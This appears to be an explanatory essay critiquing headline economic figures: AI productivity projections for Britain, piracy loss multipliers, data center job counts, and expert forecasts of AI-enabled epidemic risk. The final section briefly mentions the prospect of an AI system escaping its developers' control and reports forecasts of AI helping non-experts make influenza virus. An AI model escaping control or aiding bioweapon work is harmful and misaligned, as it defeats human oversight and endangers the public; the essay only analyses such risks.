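In December 2026 the British Chambers of Commerce, which represents local business groups, used two of Anthropic's scenarios to argue for faster adoption. Hughes (2026), in *UK must not let other countries pull ahead in use of AI*, reports that the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), modeling for the Chambers, estimated a potential boost to British GDP of more than 10 percent by the end of 2031.

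In the moderate scenario, 4 percent of tasks become 35 percent more productive by 2030. In the substantial one, 12 percent of tasks become 57 percent more productive. The task shares are products of Korinek and colleagues' inputs, with 20 percent of 20 percent giving 4 percent and 40 percent of 30 percent giving 12 percent. The Chambers left out the extreme scenario, which would have given a much larger number.

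The Chambers' 10 percent figure presumably comes from the substantial scenario, because making 4 percent of tasks 35 percent more productive adds only about 1.4 percent, even before allowing for the labor share. But in Korinek and colleagues' model, that scenario raises TFP by only 3.1 percent, so more than two-thirds of the Chambers' figure must come from something other than the direct savings, such as additional investment and the extra time to the end of 2031.

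That isn't necessarily a mistake, because Anthropic's own figures for GDP are also much larger than its figures for TFP. A chart in Brown's article puts the American economy in January 2030 at $33.56 trillion without AI and $36.34 trillion in the substantial scenario, a difference of 8.3 percent. The modest scenario adds 1.6 percent and the extreme one 32 percent. NIESR's result is in line with the 8.3 percent, but this is weak confirmation because both calculations start from the same inputs.

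The inputs also come from scenarios that Anthropic built for the United States, and British firms might adopt AI faster or slower. The Chambers' own research found that 72 percent of firms use some form of AI, but fewer than a fifth have reorganized work around it, and only a third get the returns they want.

The figure reached the newspapers under the names of a business federation and an independent research institute, although the assumptions about AI came from a company that sells AI. Hughes does name Anthropic, so a careful reader could find this out. The Chambers also drew on other interested parties that autumn. British Chambers of Commerce (2026), a book of essays on how Britain can become an "AI Adoption Superpower", has chapters by BCG's UK chief economist and by executives of Google and Microsoft, though the Chambers did not endorse the authors' opinions.

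### What the formula leaves out

The task formula counts savings on work people already do. It has no term for research or for new products, such as a medicine that nobody could have designed before.

The formula leaves out AI's effect on research, which could matter more than any of the four inputs. In the formula, AI makes existing tasks cheaper, output rises to a higher level, and growth then returns to its old rate. If AI also helped people invent things faster, the growth rate could rise. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year would make output about 5 percent higher after ten years and 16 percent higher after thirty.

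Economists disagree about how much automating research could speed up growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Aghion and colleagues found in 2017 that it could in principle lead to explosive growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back. Charles Jones, who co-wrote Anthropic's scenarios, makes a similar argument about the steps within research. If half the time it takes to develop a drug goes on laboratory and computer work and half on trials in patients, then even AI that did the first half instantly would only make development twice as fast. Tom Davidson and colleagues reply that growth could explode despite such bottlenecks if AI automates tasks quickly enough.

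Other omissions make the formula's results too favorable. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes Acemoglu's warning that cost savings are not the same as gains in welfare. If AI halves the cost of writing misleading advertisements, the advertiser's productivity rises but the public is no better off. The formula also leaves out the time displaced workers spend looking for new jobs. Korinek and colleagues include that search, but their model omits rapid advances in robotics, as Techstrong AI points out. Its result could therefore be too low if machines learn to do physical work.

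### The curve behind the government's £117 billion

The British government used the OECD's estimates of productivity growth instead of choosing the formula's inputs itself, and mainly added the timing. On its medium path, adoption grows by the same proportion every year, from 5 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2034, so the £117 billion that arrives by 2030 is about two-fifths of the ten-year gain of 10.1 percent.

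With this kind of curve, adoption rises slowly at first and then quickly, by about 1.3 percentage points in the first year and 9.4 in the last. Such growth can't continue for long, because more than 100 percent of firms would be using AI by 2038. Most economists therefore expect an S-curve, in which adoption speeds up and then levels off. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, assumes an S-curve that reaches 80 percent of AI's possible applications by 2040 in most advanced economies.

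The government's method also makes the benefit proportional to all adoption, including the 5 percent that existed in 2024. It therefore credits AI with 5/47 of the ten-year gain, about 1.1 percent of national output, on the first day. The OECD estimates growth still to come, so counting only adoption added since 2024 would be more consistent.

The table shows the government's calculation rerun with both changes. Only the £117 billion is an official figure. All three paths start at 5 percent, end at 47 percent and give the same gain in 2034.

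| Path of adoption | Adoption in 2030 | Gain in 2030, government's method | Gain counting only adoption since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional growth | 19.2% | £117bn | £97bn |
| S-curve with the shape BCG uses | 28.8% | £177bn | £163bn |
| Straight line | 30.2% | £185bn | £173bn |

Subtracting the 1.1 percent from the official result would give £87 billion, but the projection would then never reach the full 10.1 percent. Either way, the choice of curve affects the result more than the starting credit does, and the officials chose the curve that gives the lowest figure for 2030.

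A higher starting adoption rate also raises the projected benefit, even though it leaves fewer firms to adopt AI. If 10 percent of firms had been using AI in 2024 instead of 5 percent, the government's method would give £155 billion.

Yotzov and colleagues' survey allows a rough check of the government's medium path. That path implies a further productivity gain of 1.3 to 1.6 percent over any three-year period beginning in 2025 or 2026, and the executives expected 1.4 percent. The government's method fits the survey less well for the past. It implies that AI had already raised British output by 1.7 percent in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with nine in ten executives having noticed no effect. BCG also reports no clear link yet between AI adoption and productivity growth in British data.

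### What counts as adoption

The government's 5 percent adoption estimate is far below what most surveys find, because "adoption" can mean anything from one employee using a chatbot to a company rebuilding its operations.

| Measure | Date | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point in the UK government's estimate | 2024 | 5% |
| British Chambers survey, firms using AI | 2024 | 25% |
| Same survey | 2025 | 35% |
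| Same survey, latest edition | 2026 | 54% |
| Official UK survey, firms using machine learning to process data | 2026 | 8% |
| Same survey, firms using any AI | 2026 | About 35% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | 2026 report | 69% |

The British Chambers' results come from *Major jump in tech adoption as study finds half of SMEs using AI*, published by ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex. By that measure, Britain has already passed the 47 percent that the government's medium path reaches in 2034. But the survey and the government's curve measure different things, so this doesn't mean that the productivity gains have arrived eight years early.

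The share of firms using AI also hides how little many of them use it, because a company counts as an adopter whether its staff use AI all day or once a week. Among British firms that use AI, 77 percent told the government that fewer than half of their staff use it, according to BCG. Two-thirds of the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI regularly, but their average was only 1.5 hours a week. A projection that multiplies exposed tasks by the share of firms using AI assumes that those firms use it for most of the tasks it could help with, which is not true at present.

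### BCG's £400 billion to £1 trillion

In 2026, the consultancy BCG published three scenarios for Britain. In the first, every sector uses off-the-shelf AI tools, which adds about £400 billion over a decade. In the second, six heavily exposed sectors, including finance and professional services, also install custom tools and reorganize their work around them, which raises the total to £900 billion. In the third, six more sectors do the same, which raises it to £1 trillion.

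BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* uses a close relative of the task formula:

TFP gain in a sector = gain per worker using AI × exposure × change in adoption

BCG then weights the sectors by size, adds them up and converts the result to labor productivity. It models AI adoption on the spread of the internet among British businesses, using an S-curve that rises from 8 percent of firms in 2026 to 76 percent in 2036, with the fastest growth around 2031 and 2032. Unlike the government, BCG does not count gains from adoption that had already happened.

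The 8 percent figure is the narrow measure in the table above, which counts firms that use machine learning to process data. BCG chose it over the 35 percent that use any AI because it sensibly wanted to measure AI that is part of a firm's operations. But the upper end of the curve comes from the share of businesses that eventually used the internet at all. The projected increase of 68 percentage points therefore starts with a strict definition of adoption and ends with a loose one. Starting from 35 percent would reduce the increase to 41 points.

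BCG describes its estimates as conservative, mainly because they assume that AI never improves beyond its current abilities. That is a cautious assumption for a projection to 2036, but other choices push the figures up. Where a source gave a range of productivity gains, BCG used the top. It also combined academic trials with results from its own clients, who are probably not typical of British firms.

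BCG's treatment of labor costs matters more. In Acemoglu's formula, an hour saved reduces only the labor part of a firm's costs, so he multiplies by the labor share. BCG counts a 15 percent time saving as a 15 percent gain in TFP. It then divides by a labor share of 0.57 to get the gain in labor productivity, a step that allows for the extra equipment more productive firms buy. If BCG had first multiplied by the labor share, as Acemoglu does, the two steps would have canceled out and its totals would have been 43 percent lower, at roughly £230 billion to £570 billion.

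BCG followed the OECD and Goldman Sachs in this, and the method is right when workers use the saved time to produce more with the same equipment. It is too generous when the firm just pays for fewer hours. (BCG attributes the 0.57 to Acemoglu, but according to MIT Stone Center his figure is 53.5 percent and 57 percent is Aghion and Bunel's. Using the correct one would have raised BCG's totals by about 7 percent.)

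BCG's two documents also differ on the first scenario. The report includes moderately exposed occupations, while the methodology excludes them on the grounds that off-the-shelf tools do little for them. A reader can't tell which version produced the £400 billion.

The most valuable result for BCG is the extra £500–600 billion from custom tools and redesigned work, since companies hire consultancies to help with both. Firms that only hand out chatbots may well gain less than firms that change how they work, but the size of the difference depends on sector estimates drawn partly from BCG's own projects, which outsiders can't check.

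### When £400 billion is not £400 billion

BCG's £400 billion is the sum of ten years of gains, while the £400 billion in Google's study appears to be the gain in 2030 alone. BCG doesn't publish annual figures, but its curve and total imply gains of about £24 billion in 2030 and £78 billion in 2036 in the first scenario. Google's figure for 2030 is therefore about 16 times as large as BCG's.

| Projection | Headline figure | What it measures | Gain in 2030 alone |
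|---|---|---|---|
| Public First for Google | Over £400bn | Apparently one year, 2030 | Over £400bn |
| UK government, medium path | £120bn | One year, 2030 | £117bn |
| BCG, off-the-shelf tools | £400bn | Total for 2027–2036 | About £24bn |
| BCG, custom tools in 12 sectors | £1tn | Total for 2027–2036 | About £61bn |

BCG's trillion is the largest headline in the table, but for 2030 it implies about half of the government's £120 billion.

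Google's figure is higher than the government's partly because Public First assumed faster adoption. Public First must also have assumed a larger effect once firms have adopted AI. Even if all of the government's ten-year benefit had arrived by 2030, the gain would be about £290 billion in the medium case and £380 billion in the rapid one, still less than Google's £400 billion.

Public First assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years to arrive, which gives an idea of its size. The £400 billion is about 14 percent of the output the government expects in 2030. If the benefit arrived in equal steps from 2023, 70 percent of it would be in place by 2030 with a ten-year diffusion and 35 percent with a twenty-year one. The full effect would then have to be 20 percent of output with the ten-year diffusion and 40 percent with the twenty-year one. If the benefit followed an S-curve over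 a long diffusion, the full effect would have to be larger still. Public First may have had reasons to expect an effect this large, but "over £400 billion by 2030" makes it sound much less dramatic.

The same ambiguity can occur within one projection. The claim that AI could boost British GDP by £550 billion by 2035 comes from *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, a Public First study for Microsoft. That wording suggests annual GDP would be £550 billion higher. But Microsoft's announcement also calls it a £550 billion opportunity "over the next 10 years", which sounds like a total for the decade. If it is a total and the gains follow BCG's curve, the gain in the final year would be only about £107 billion.

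Growth rates can mislead in the same way. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year and BCG's second scenario is 0.7, but the first is for TFP and the second is for labor productivity. Converted to labor productivity with the same labor share, Aghion and Bunel's rate becomes about 1.2 points, near the top of the government's range. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* gives 0.5 to 0.7 points a year for closing Britain's "AI ambition gap", which is the benefit of removing a shortfall rather than everything AI will add.

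Some growth that people attribute to AI doesn't depend on anyone using it. The accountancy and consulting firm EY raised its forecast for British growth in 2026 from 0.9 to 1.6 percent because of AI investment (Ingham, 2026, *EY lifts UK growth forecast to 1.6 per cent on AI investment*). Building a data center adds to GDP in the year of construction even if its computers later turn out to be useless. EY also said that AI could add £50 billion to the economy by 2030. That is close to the bottom of the government's range if EY means £50 billion a year, and far below it if EY means a total for the years up to 2030.

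## Baselines, transfers and multipliers

An author can measure a direct effect correctly, such as a studio's lost sales or a data center's payroll, and still reach a misleading total by counting money that has only changed hands, counting the same money several times, or using a baseline in which people would otherwise have done nothing. The best-known piracy studies, Google's impact report and the data center industry's job figures all have at least one of these problems, and so do some of their critics' numbers.

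### Money that changes hands

Suppose someone downloads a $12 album that they would otherwise have bought, so the substitution rate for this copy is 1. Sanchez (2008) pointed out in *750,000 lost jobs?* that the record industry loses $12, but the listener still has $12 to spend on something else. If they buy a pizza, the pizzeria gains what the record industry lost. The $12 is a transfer, and total spending in the economy stays the same.

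A listener who downloads an album benefits from having it. Economists measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it. According to GAO, Rob and Waldfogel's survey of American students found that downloading cut spending on music by $25 per student but raised consumer surplus by $70. On those numbers, the students gained more than the industry lost. But the survey covered only undergraduates, and the comparison leaves out any albums that musicians never record because they expect to earn less.

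The transfer argument works only if the money stays in the economy that the author is measuring. A Canadian who pirates a Hollywood film and buys a Canadian pizza instead costs the American economy money, even though the world economy loses nothing.

Opponents of copyright enforcement have overstated the argument. *Steal a Little*, a post on The Illusion of More, a blog that defends copyright, quotes Matt Schruers, a lobbyist for the technology trade association CCIA. He wrote that the GAO had observed that piracy's effects within the United States are "mainly redistributions". The phrase appears in the GAO's audit, but the auditors were reporting the opinion of one expert they had interviewed. In their own summary, they wrote that the general view among experts and in the literature was that the harms outweighed the benefits, though nobody could measure the net effect.

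Investment can move from one use to another in the same way. In 2012 Congress was considering SOPA, a bill that would have let courts order American internet companies to block foreign sites suspected of piracy. In *SOPA*, a column for Fortune, Mitchell (2012) ridiculed the film industry's figures but thought a study commissioned by Google looked "bulletproof". In that study, nearly three-quarters of technology investors said they would be less likely to invest in internet content companies if such a law passed. They would presumably have invested the money elsewhere, so the survey is evidence of a possible loss to content companies but not to the economy as a whole.

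### How $6.1 billion became $20.5 billion

Stephen Siwek, a consultant at Economists Incorporated, wrote a series of piracy studies for the Institute for Policy Innovation, a free-market think tank in Texas. He had also written annual studies of the copyright industries for an alliance of rights holders. *The True Cost of Motion Picture Piracy to the U.S. Economy* (Siwek, 2006) started from L.E.K.'s estimate that piracy had cost the major studios $6.1 billion in 2005.

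Siwek first added the losses of American cinemas and video shops, taking care not to count the studios' share twice. L.E.K. put lost cinema ticket sales for the studios' films at $630 million, but the $6.1 billion already included the studios' $253 million share of that, so Siwek added only the remaining $377 million. The same subtraction for video sales and rentals gave $874 million, which brought the direct loss to $7.3 billion.

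Siwek then applied multipliers from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's RIMS II model. The multiplier for films in California was 2.94, meaning that each extra dollar of film sales comes with $2.94 of sales across all the state's industries, including the original dollar. For New York it was 2.60. He averaged the two states' multipliers, weighted by film industry employment, and used a similar average of eight states for the shops.

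| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Studios' worldwide loss | $6.08bn |
| Cinemas' loss | $0.38bn |
| Video shops' loss | $0.87bn |
| Direct loss | $7.33bn |
| Studios and cinemas, multiplied by about 2.88 | $18.56bn |
| Video shops, multiplied by about 2.20 | $1.92bn |
| Total lost output | $20.48bn |

Siwek's estimate is 3.4 times L.E.K.'s figure. He also calculated that piracy had reduced employment by 141,030 jobs, two-thirds of them outside film and retail. *The True Cost of Copyright Industry Piracy to the U.S. Economy* (Siwek, 2007) extended the method to music, software and video games and produced the institute's $58 billion figure.

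Tim Lee, who worked for another free-market think tank, objected that this counts the same dollars repeatedly. In Technology Liberation Front's *Texas-Size Sophistry* (2006), he gave the example of a studio that sells a DVD to a Canadian for $10, then pays $7 to the company that made the disc and $2 to the one that shipped it. The three companies' sales add up to $19, but only $10 has come into the country, of which the studio keeps $1.

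Siwek called his total "output", which is the correct term for the sum of all firms' sales. But GDP counts only the value that each firm adds. *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis* (Bess and Ambargis, 2011), written by two economists at the bureau that runs RIMS II, lists confusing output with GDP among the common mistakes people make with the model. Siwek's title made this mistake more likely by referring to the "true cost" to the American economy. Mitchell reported that the industry was still giving $20.5 billion in 2012 as the cost of film piracy to the economy.

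Lee overcorrected when he wrote that an extra $6.1 billion from abroad would raise American incomes by precisely $6.1 billion. That is roughly right if everyone who would work on the extra films already has a job. If some of them are unemployed, the wages they earn and spend can raise incomes further. He also treated the whole loss as foreign money, although Americans would have paid about a third of Siwek's $7.3 billion.

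In L.E.K.'s figures, foreign customers account for $4.8 billion of the loss. The other $2.6 billion, including the cinemas' and shops' share, is money that Americans kept and could spend on other things in the United States. If that spending supported about as much activity as film spending would have, the domestic loss cancels out, and Siwek's total falls from $20.5 billion to about $13.7 billion.

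Techdirt's *Cato Institute Digs Into MPAA's Own Research* (2012) reports that Sanchez, by then at the Cato Institute, concluded that SOPA would save no jobs on net. The bill would have kept Americans from reaching pirate sites, but any extra money they spent on films would mostly have come out of their other purchases. It would also have done little about piracy by foreigners, which caused most of the studios' losses.

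Siwek's multipliers also require the film industry to produce more. A film is already finished when people pirate it, so selling more copies creates little work unless the studio spends the money on new films. Siwek argued that competition would force studios to spend it on more films, more expensive films or more marketing. That is plausible for part of the money, but shareholders and stars would probably take some of it.

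GAO's auditors raised the transfer objection to this use of RIMS II, and most of the experts they interviewed were reluctant to use multipliers for piracy at all. But the auditors accepted that such studies confirm harm beyond the industry whose work people copy. Dan Glickman, then head of the studios' trade association, called this a "harmful domino effect", according to NZ Herald's *Study shows huge cost of movie piracy*.

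Siwek's sponsor, the Institute for Policy Innovation, read the audit selectively. In *The High Cost of Crime*, it welcomed the finding that piracy is a sizable problem but dismissed the material on positive effects as hyperbole, saying the auditors had cited no economic studies to support it. The auditors had in fact described Rob and Waldfogel's study, including the $70 gain.

### When a multiplier is legitimate

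RIMS II is a reasonable tool for local projects. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2025) recommends it to planners and officials who want to know how a project might affect a county or metropolitan area. In an older description, the Bureau wrote that the model's multipliers are best for small changes in a regional economy and give only order-of-magnitude results.

Bess and Ambargis give the example of a university near Austin, Texas, that expands and attracts 500 students from elsewhere, who pay $10 million in tuition. The multipliers give $21.9 million in output, $13.0 million in value added and 240 full-time and part-time jobs. The calculation is legitimate because the money is new to the area, since without the expansion the students would have lived and paid tuition somewhere else.

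Two other examples from Bess and Ambargis show how the same calculation can go wrong. If an amusement park builds a rollercoaster and draws customers from another park in the region, only the region's net increase in ticket sales should be counted. And a park can sell more tickets without hiring more people, whereas the model assumes that jobs rise in proportion to sales. The model also assumes that firms can find all the extra workers they need at current wages. If nearly everyone already has a job, the park's hiring leaves other employers short of workers. For these reasons, Bess and Ambargis write, many analysts treat the results as upper bounds.

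The university's value added was 59 percent of its output. If the film industry had the same ratio, which is only a guess, the $13.7 billion in output lost to foreign piracy would be about $8 billion of GDP. That is closer to L.E.K.'s original estimate than to Siwek's headline figure. It still depends on L.E.K.'s survey, on studios spending the extra money on production, and on idle workers being available for the work.

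### Google's factor of eight

In addition to its £400 billion figure for AI, Public First's report for Google estimates that Google's existing products would help provide £118 billion of economic activity in Britain in 2023. That total includes separate estimates of the value of AdSense (which places advertisements on other companies' websites), Google Cloud and the Android phone system. For Google Ads, the advertisements next to search results, Public First estimated what British firms spent and multiplied that by 8.

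| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| What a firm makes per £1 spent on search ads | £2 | A 2009 paper by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time |
| Clicks on ordinary search results for each click on an ad | 5 | A 2009 paper by Jansen and Spink |
| Value of an ordinary click compared with an ad click | 70% | Google's estimate |

A firm that spends £1 on ads makes £2 from them. For each paid click, it also gets five free ones, each worth 70% as much, which bring in 5 × 0.7 × £2 = £7. The total is £9, or £8 after subtracting the cost of the ads.

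£7 of the £9 comes from clicks the firm didn't pay for. If Public First had counted only the ads, the factor would have been 1. A report on Google's impact should include the free clicks, since they have value, but the estimate of that value depends on a ratio and a percentage that may well have changed since 2009. Halving either one reduces the factor from 8 to 4.5. Halving the return on ads reduces it to 3.5, because the value of the free clicks is also calculated from that £2.

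Two of the three inputs come from Google or its chief economist, which makes them hard for outsiders to check, though not necessarily wrong. It is also unclear whether the £2 that a firm "makes" is revenue or profit. If it is revenue, the formula fails to subtract the cost of the goods the firm sells.

The larger problem is the baseline, because the formula subtracts what firms paid for the ads but not what they would have earned without Google. People would still have found plumbers through another search engine, a directory or a neighbor, and plumbers would have advertised elsewhere. Suppose these alternatives had brought firms £7 instead of £9 for the same £1 of spending. Firms would have been £6 better off without Google and are £8 better off with it, so Google adds £2. If half of that is business one British plumber took from another, the British economy gains £1.

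These numbers are invented, and Google's real contribution could be much larger. It is probably larger for exports, because a foreign customer's money is new to the British economy rather than transferred within it. Public First estimated that Google's search engine and ads helped British firms export over £20 billion of goods and services, though some of those firms would have found foreign buyers in other ways.

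For consumers, Public First used a much better baseline. It asked people whether they would rather keep Google Search or give it up for a month in return for a payment, which it varied at random from £1.25 to £500. Respondents can take into account the other search engines available to them, so their answers concern the difference Google makes. The answers are still hypothetical, since nobody had to give anything up.

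The wording also varies within the report. In the executive summary, Google's products "help provide" £118 billion in economic activity, which is vague but cautious. In her foreword, Google's UK head writes that they "will create" £118 billion in economic value. The summary also compares the figure with the economies of Manchester and Birmingham, which suggests the £118 billion is a share of GDP.

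### Jobs that data centers "support"

The Data Center Coalition, the trade association for the American data center industry, pays the accounting and consulting firm PwC for estimates of the industry's economic contribution. According to PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), the industry supported 5.5 million jobs in 2024. About 1 million of these were in the industry itself. The other 4.5 million were at suppliers, at firms that built and equipped data centers, and at businesses where all these workers spent their wages.

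In a note on interpreting the results, PwC writes that they represent activity supported by the industry, "not activity newly created". The job of an electrician who spent 2024 wiring data centers counts as supported even if she would otherwise have spent the year wiring hospitals.

That makes the figure a gross one and lets different industries count the same person. A study for the construction industry would include the electrician too. If every industry claimed 4.5 jobs elsewhere for each of its own, the total would be five and a half times the number of jobs in the country.

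PwC's count of supported jobs rose by about 781,000 from 2023 to 2024, but jobs in the industry itself rose by only 300. About 611,000 of the added jobs, or 78 percent, came from spending on buildings and equipment, and they last only as long as companies keep building at the same pace. Without that spending, PwC's multiplier falls from 5.5 to 3.8.

Bess and Ambargis advise against using RIMS II multipliers to estimate the total contribution of an existing industry. Such a calculation in effect removes the whole industry and assumes that everyone else carries on as before, whereas people and money would move to other uses. They suggest instead reporting how many people the industry employs and what it pays them. PwC used IMPLAN, a different model of the same type, so the warning probably applies there too.

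People who quote these studies tend to drop PwC's caution. Levin (2025), a witness statement to Congress that cites the previous edition, describes the industry as "generating" $404 billion in labor income. A fact sheet from AGC, a builders' trade group, describes the nearly 74,000 jobs in a Virginia estimate as "created/supported", treating the two words as equivalent.

The size of the industry is also in dispute. Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against data centers, objected that PwC's previous edition counted everyone in a broad government category for data processing, which gave 603,000 direct jobs in 2023. Virginia has the most data center capacity of any state but ranked only ninth for these jobs. The top three were California, Texas and Florida, which have large populations. PwC widened the definition in its next edition, and its count of direct jobs for 2023 rose to 1,004,780.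 The total of direct and supported jobs for that year stayed at about 4.7 million, so the change seems mostly to have reclassified some 400,000 supported jobs as direct.

Film and music lobbyists had made a cruder version of this mistake in their claims about harm. Mitchell reports that the US Chamber of Commerce said pirate sites "threaten" more than 19 million American jobs. The Chamber had counted everyone whose job depends on intellectual property, including the technology workers whose employers opposed SOPA. The claim makes sense only if piracy could wipe out all those industries.

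### What researchers find when they supply a baseline

To find out how many jobs a data center adds, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. Companies choose places that are already growing, so researchers who compare those places with ordinary counties, as some industry-sponsored reports do, attribute growth to the data center that began before it arrived. Brookings researchers instead compared places where companies built data centers with places where they announced one and then canceled it.

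Researchers found that data centers do create local jobs. In areas that got their first large data center, employment in data processing rose by 56 percent over ten years. That is a large effect on a sector that is often small. An area with 500 data processing workers would gain 280 more.

Other researchers, writing in Site Selection, a magazine for companies choosing locations, used data on about 770 facilities. They compared 93 counties that got their first large data center with weighted combinations of similar counties that never had one. They warn that tax incentives may subsidize investments that companies would have made anyway. A third study, described in Fortune (2026), found that the benefits were largest in urban, developed places and that the local economy mattered more than the data center.

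Critics of subsidies have their own headline figures. The watchdog group Good Jobs First studied 11 data centers for which Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and Facebook had received more than $2 billion in public support. The centers would provide 1,174 long-term jobs at a cost of $1.95 million each, the study's author reported in Common Dreams (2016).

This figure is also incomplete, because it leaves out construction work, suppliers and the taxes that data centers pay. Counting them would make the subsidies look better. But the figure credits the subsidies with all 1,174 jobs, which favors the companies. AIER's *Plan of Record*, a draft research plan from a free-market institute, cites a review by the economist Timothy Bartik in which incentives decided about 12 percent of companies' location choices, with estimates ranging from 2 to 25 percent. If 12 percent applied here, the subsidies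 would have cost about $16 million for each long-term job they brought. The true cost could be well below that, because many data centers don't need to be near their customers, so tax breaks may influence their location more than they do for most businesses.

Better records would settle some of this. According to Good Jobs First (2025), 36 states give data centers tax breaks, but none publishes both the number of jobs companies promised and the number they created.

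### Costs that firms would have paid anyway

Estimates of what a regulation will cost need a baseline too. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, published a large estimate of what the EU's AI Act would cost European business. The estimate drew on a study by other researchers, who disputed the figure, partly because firms would have done some of the required work without the law.

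Suppose a law requires testing and record-keeping that cost €100,000 for each AI product. A careful company already spends €70,000 of that because its customers want software that works, so the law costs it only €30,000 per product. For 1,000 such products, the law costs €30 million, but an author who counts the full cost gets €100 million. A supporter of the law could make the opposite mistake by assuming that every company is already this careful, when some do no testing and would have to pay the full €100,000.

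### Telling gross from net in a report's own words

The wording is usually the first clue to whether a figure is gross or net. "Supports", "contributes", "enables", "helps provide" and "at risk" normally go with gross figures. "Creates", "adds" and "costs the economy" imply a net figure, but authors and journalists often use them for gross ones, so readers need to check which is meant.

A reader can check whether a figure is net or gross by looking in the report for the baseline scenario it is compared with and the gains or losses to other people that were subtracted from it. If the report omits either, the reader can treat the figure as gross.

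Siwek's $20.5 billion estimate uses a world without film piracy as its baseline, but he didn't subtract what Americans spent elsewhere. For Google Ads, Public First subtracted the cost of the ads but didn't describe how firms would have found customers without Google. PwC states that the jobs in its estimate are not newly created.

### Why gross losses still matter

A gross figure can still be the right one to use, because the people who lose from a transfer are rarely the ones who gain. If music sales fall and restaurant sales rise, a sound engineer who loses his job gets no share of the restaurants' profits. He may need months to find other work, and it may pay less. The Illusion of More makes this argument about workers in the creative industries and adds that people who lose their jobs stop being customers for everyone else's products.

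The blog's author also jokes that, by the logic of transfers, he could shoplift groceries for three years and spend the savings on a yacht. Theft can be wrong even if it leaves GDP unchanged, so the joke is a good reply to anyone who uses the transfer argument to excuse piracy. But it doesn't make $20.5 billion a better estimate of what piracy costs the economy.

The same reasoning applies to PMP's estimate that AI will cost people who translate and adapt films and series about €1.3 billion in 2028. Much of that money would go to producers as lower costs or to viewers as lower prices, so the economy as a whole might lose nothing or even gain. A government that wants to know how many translators will need help still needs the €1.3 billion estimate. Likewise, a county official can reasonably count jobs that a data center draws from the next county as a gain, while a national government that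 subsidizes the move pays for jobs the country already had.

A transfer can also become a real loss over time. GAO's auditors thought that piracy might slow economic growth if companies responded to lower revenue by investing less in new products. If AI leads human writers and composers to create less for the same reason, the public will lose the works they would otherwise have made. That loss may be the rights holders' strongest economic argument, but neither a multiplier nor a count of lost royalties measures it.

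## Probabilities of rare disasters

Nobody has yet started an epidemic with AI's help, and no AI system has escaped its developers' control and caused a catastrophe, so people who estimate the chances of such events have no sales data or past rates to work from. Safety groups and AI companies publish estimates anyway, although the most important input, the probability, is even harder to observe than a substitution rate.

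### How people estimate something that has never happened

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a rare disaster is to ask specialists and report the median answer. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, mentions a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. Specialists know the subject, but many chose it because it worried them, and their funding may depend on others sharing that worry.

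Researchers therefore also recruit superforecasters, people who have done well in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments mostly cover the near future, and a good record in them doesn't show that someone can tell a chance of 1 in 300 from a chance of 1 in 3,000.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and experts together in a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), 170 people, half from each group, debated 59 questions. They revised their forecasts after talking within their own group, and again after talking with the other group. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally gave biological catastrophes a lower probability than experts did. The gap was smallest for natural diseases, where superforecasters gave 1 percent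 and experts gave 0.85 percent, probably because both groups could start from the same history of plagues.

A conditional question asks how likely a disaster would be if something else happened first, such as AI passing a certain test. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can then compare their views on what would follow. A risk model divides the disaster into steps and multiplies the estimates for each, much as a growth projection multiplies a series of estimates. Critics can dispute one step at a time, but the errors multiply too, and most of the estimates may be guesses.

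### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. A 1 percent chance of losing £1 million is an expected loss of £10,000.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely people were to cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3 percent. A quarter answered 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter answered 1 percent or more.

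Suppose such an outbreak would kill a million people, and a safeguard costing $1 billion a year would halve its probability. The table values each life at $8.3 million, the rate Righetti's figures imply.

| Forecast | Probability per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected deaths avoided | Value of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | 50 | 25 | $0.2bn |
| Median | 0.3% | 3,000 | 1,500 | $12.5bn |
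| Upper quartile | 1% | 10,000 | 5,000 | $42bn |

The lowest and highest probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, but the safeguard is worth a fifth of its cost at the lowest and 42 times its cost at the highest. An error in the death toll would probably matter less, since reducing it from a million to half a million would only halve the figures in the last column.

Waiting to see whether such an outbreak happens won't settle the question soon. The chance of ten years without one would be 97 percent if the true probability were 0.3 percent a year, and still 86 percent if it were 1.5 percent.

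### The 2025 study of AI and epidemics

The figure of 1.5 percent comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. It asked for the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, and how various assumptions about AI would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary memo gives the median expert's answers:

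| Assumption | Risk per year |
|---|---|
| None (the baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

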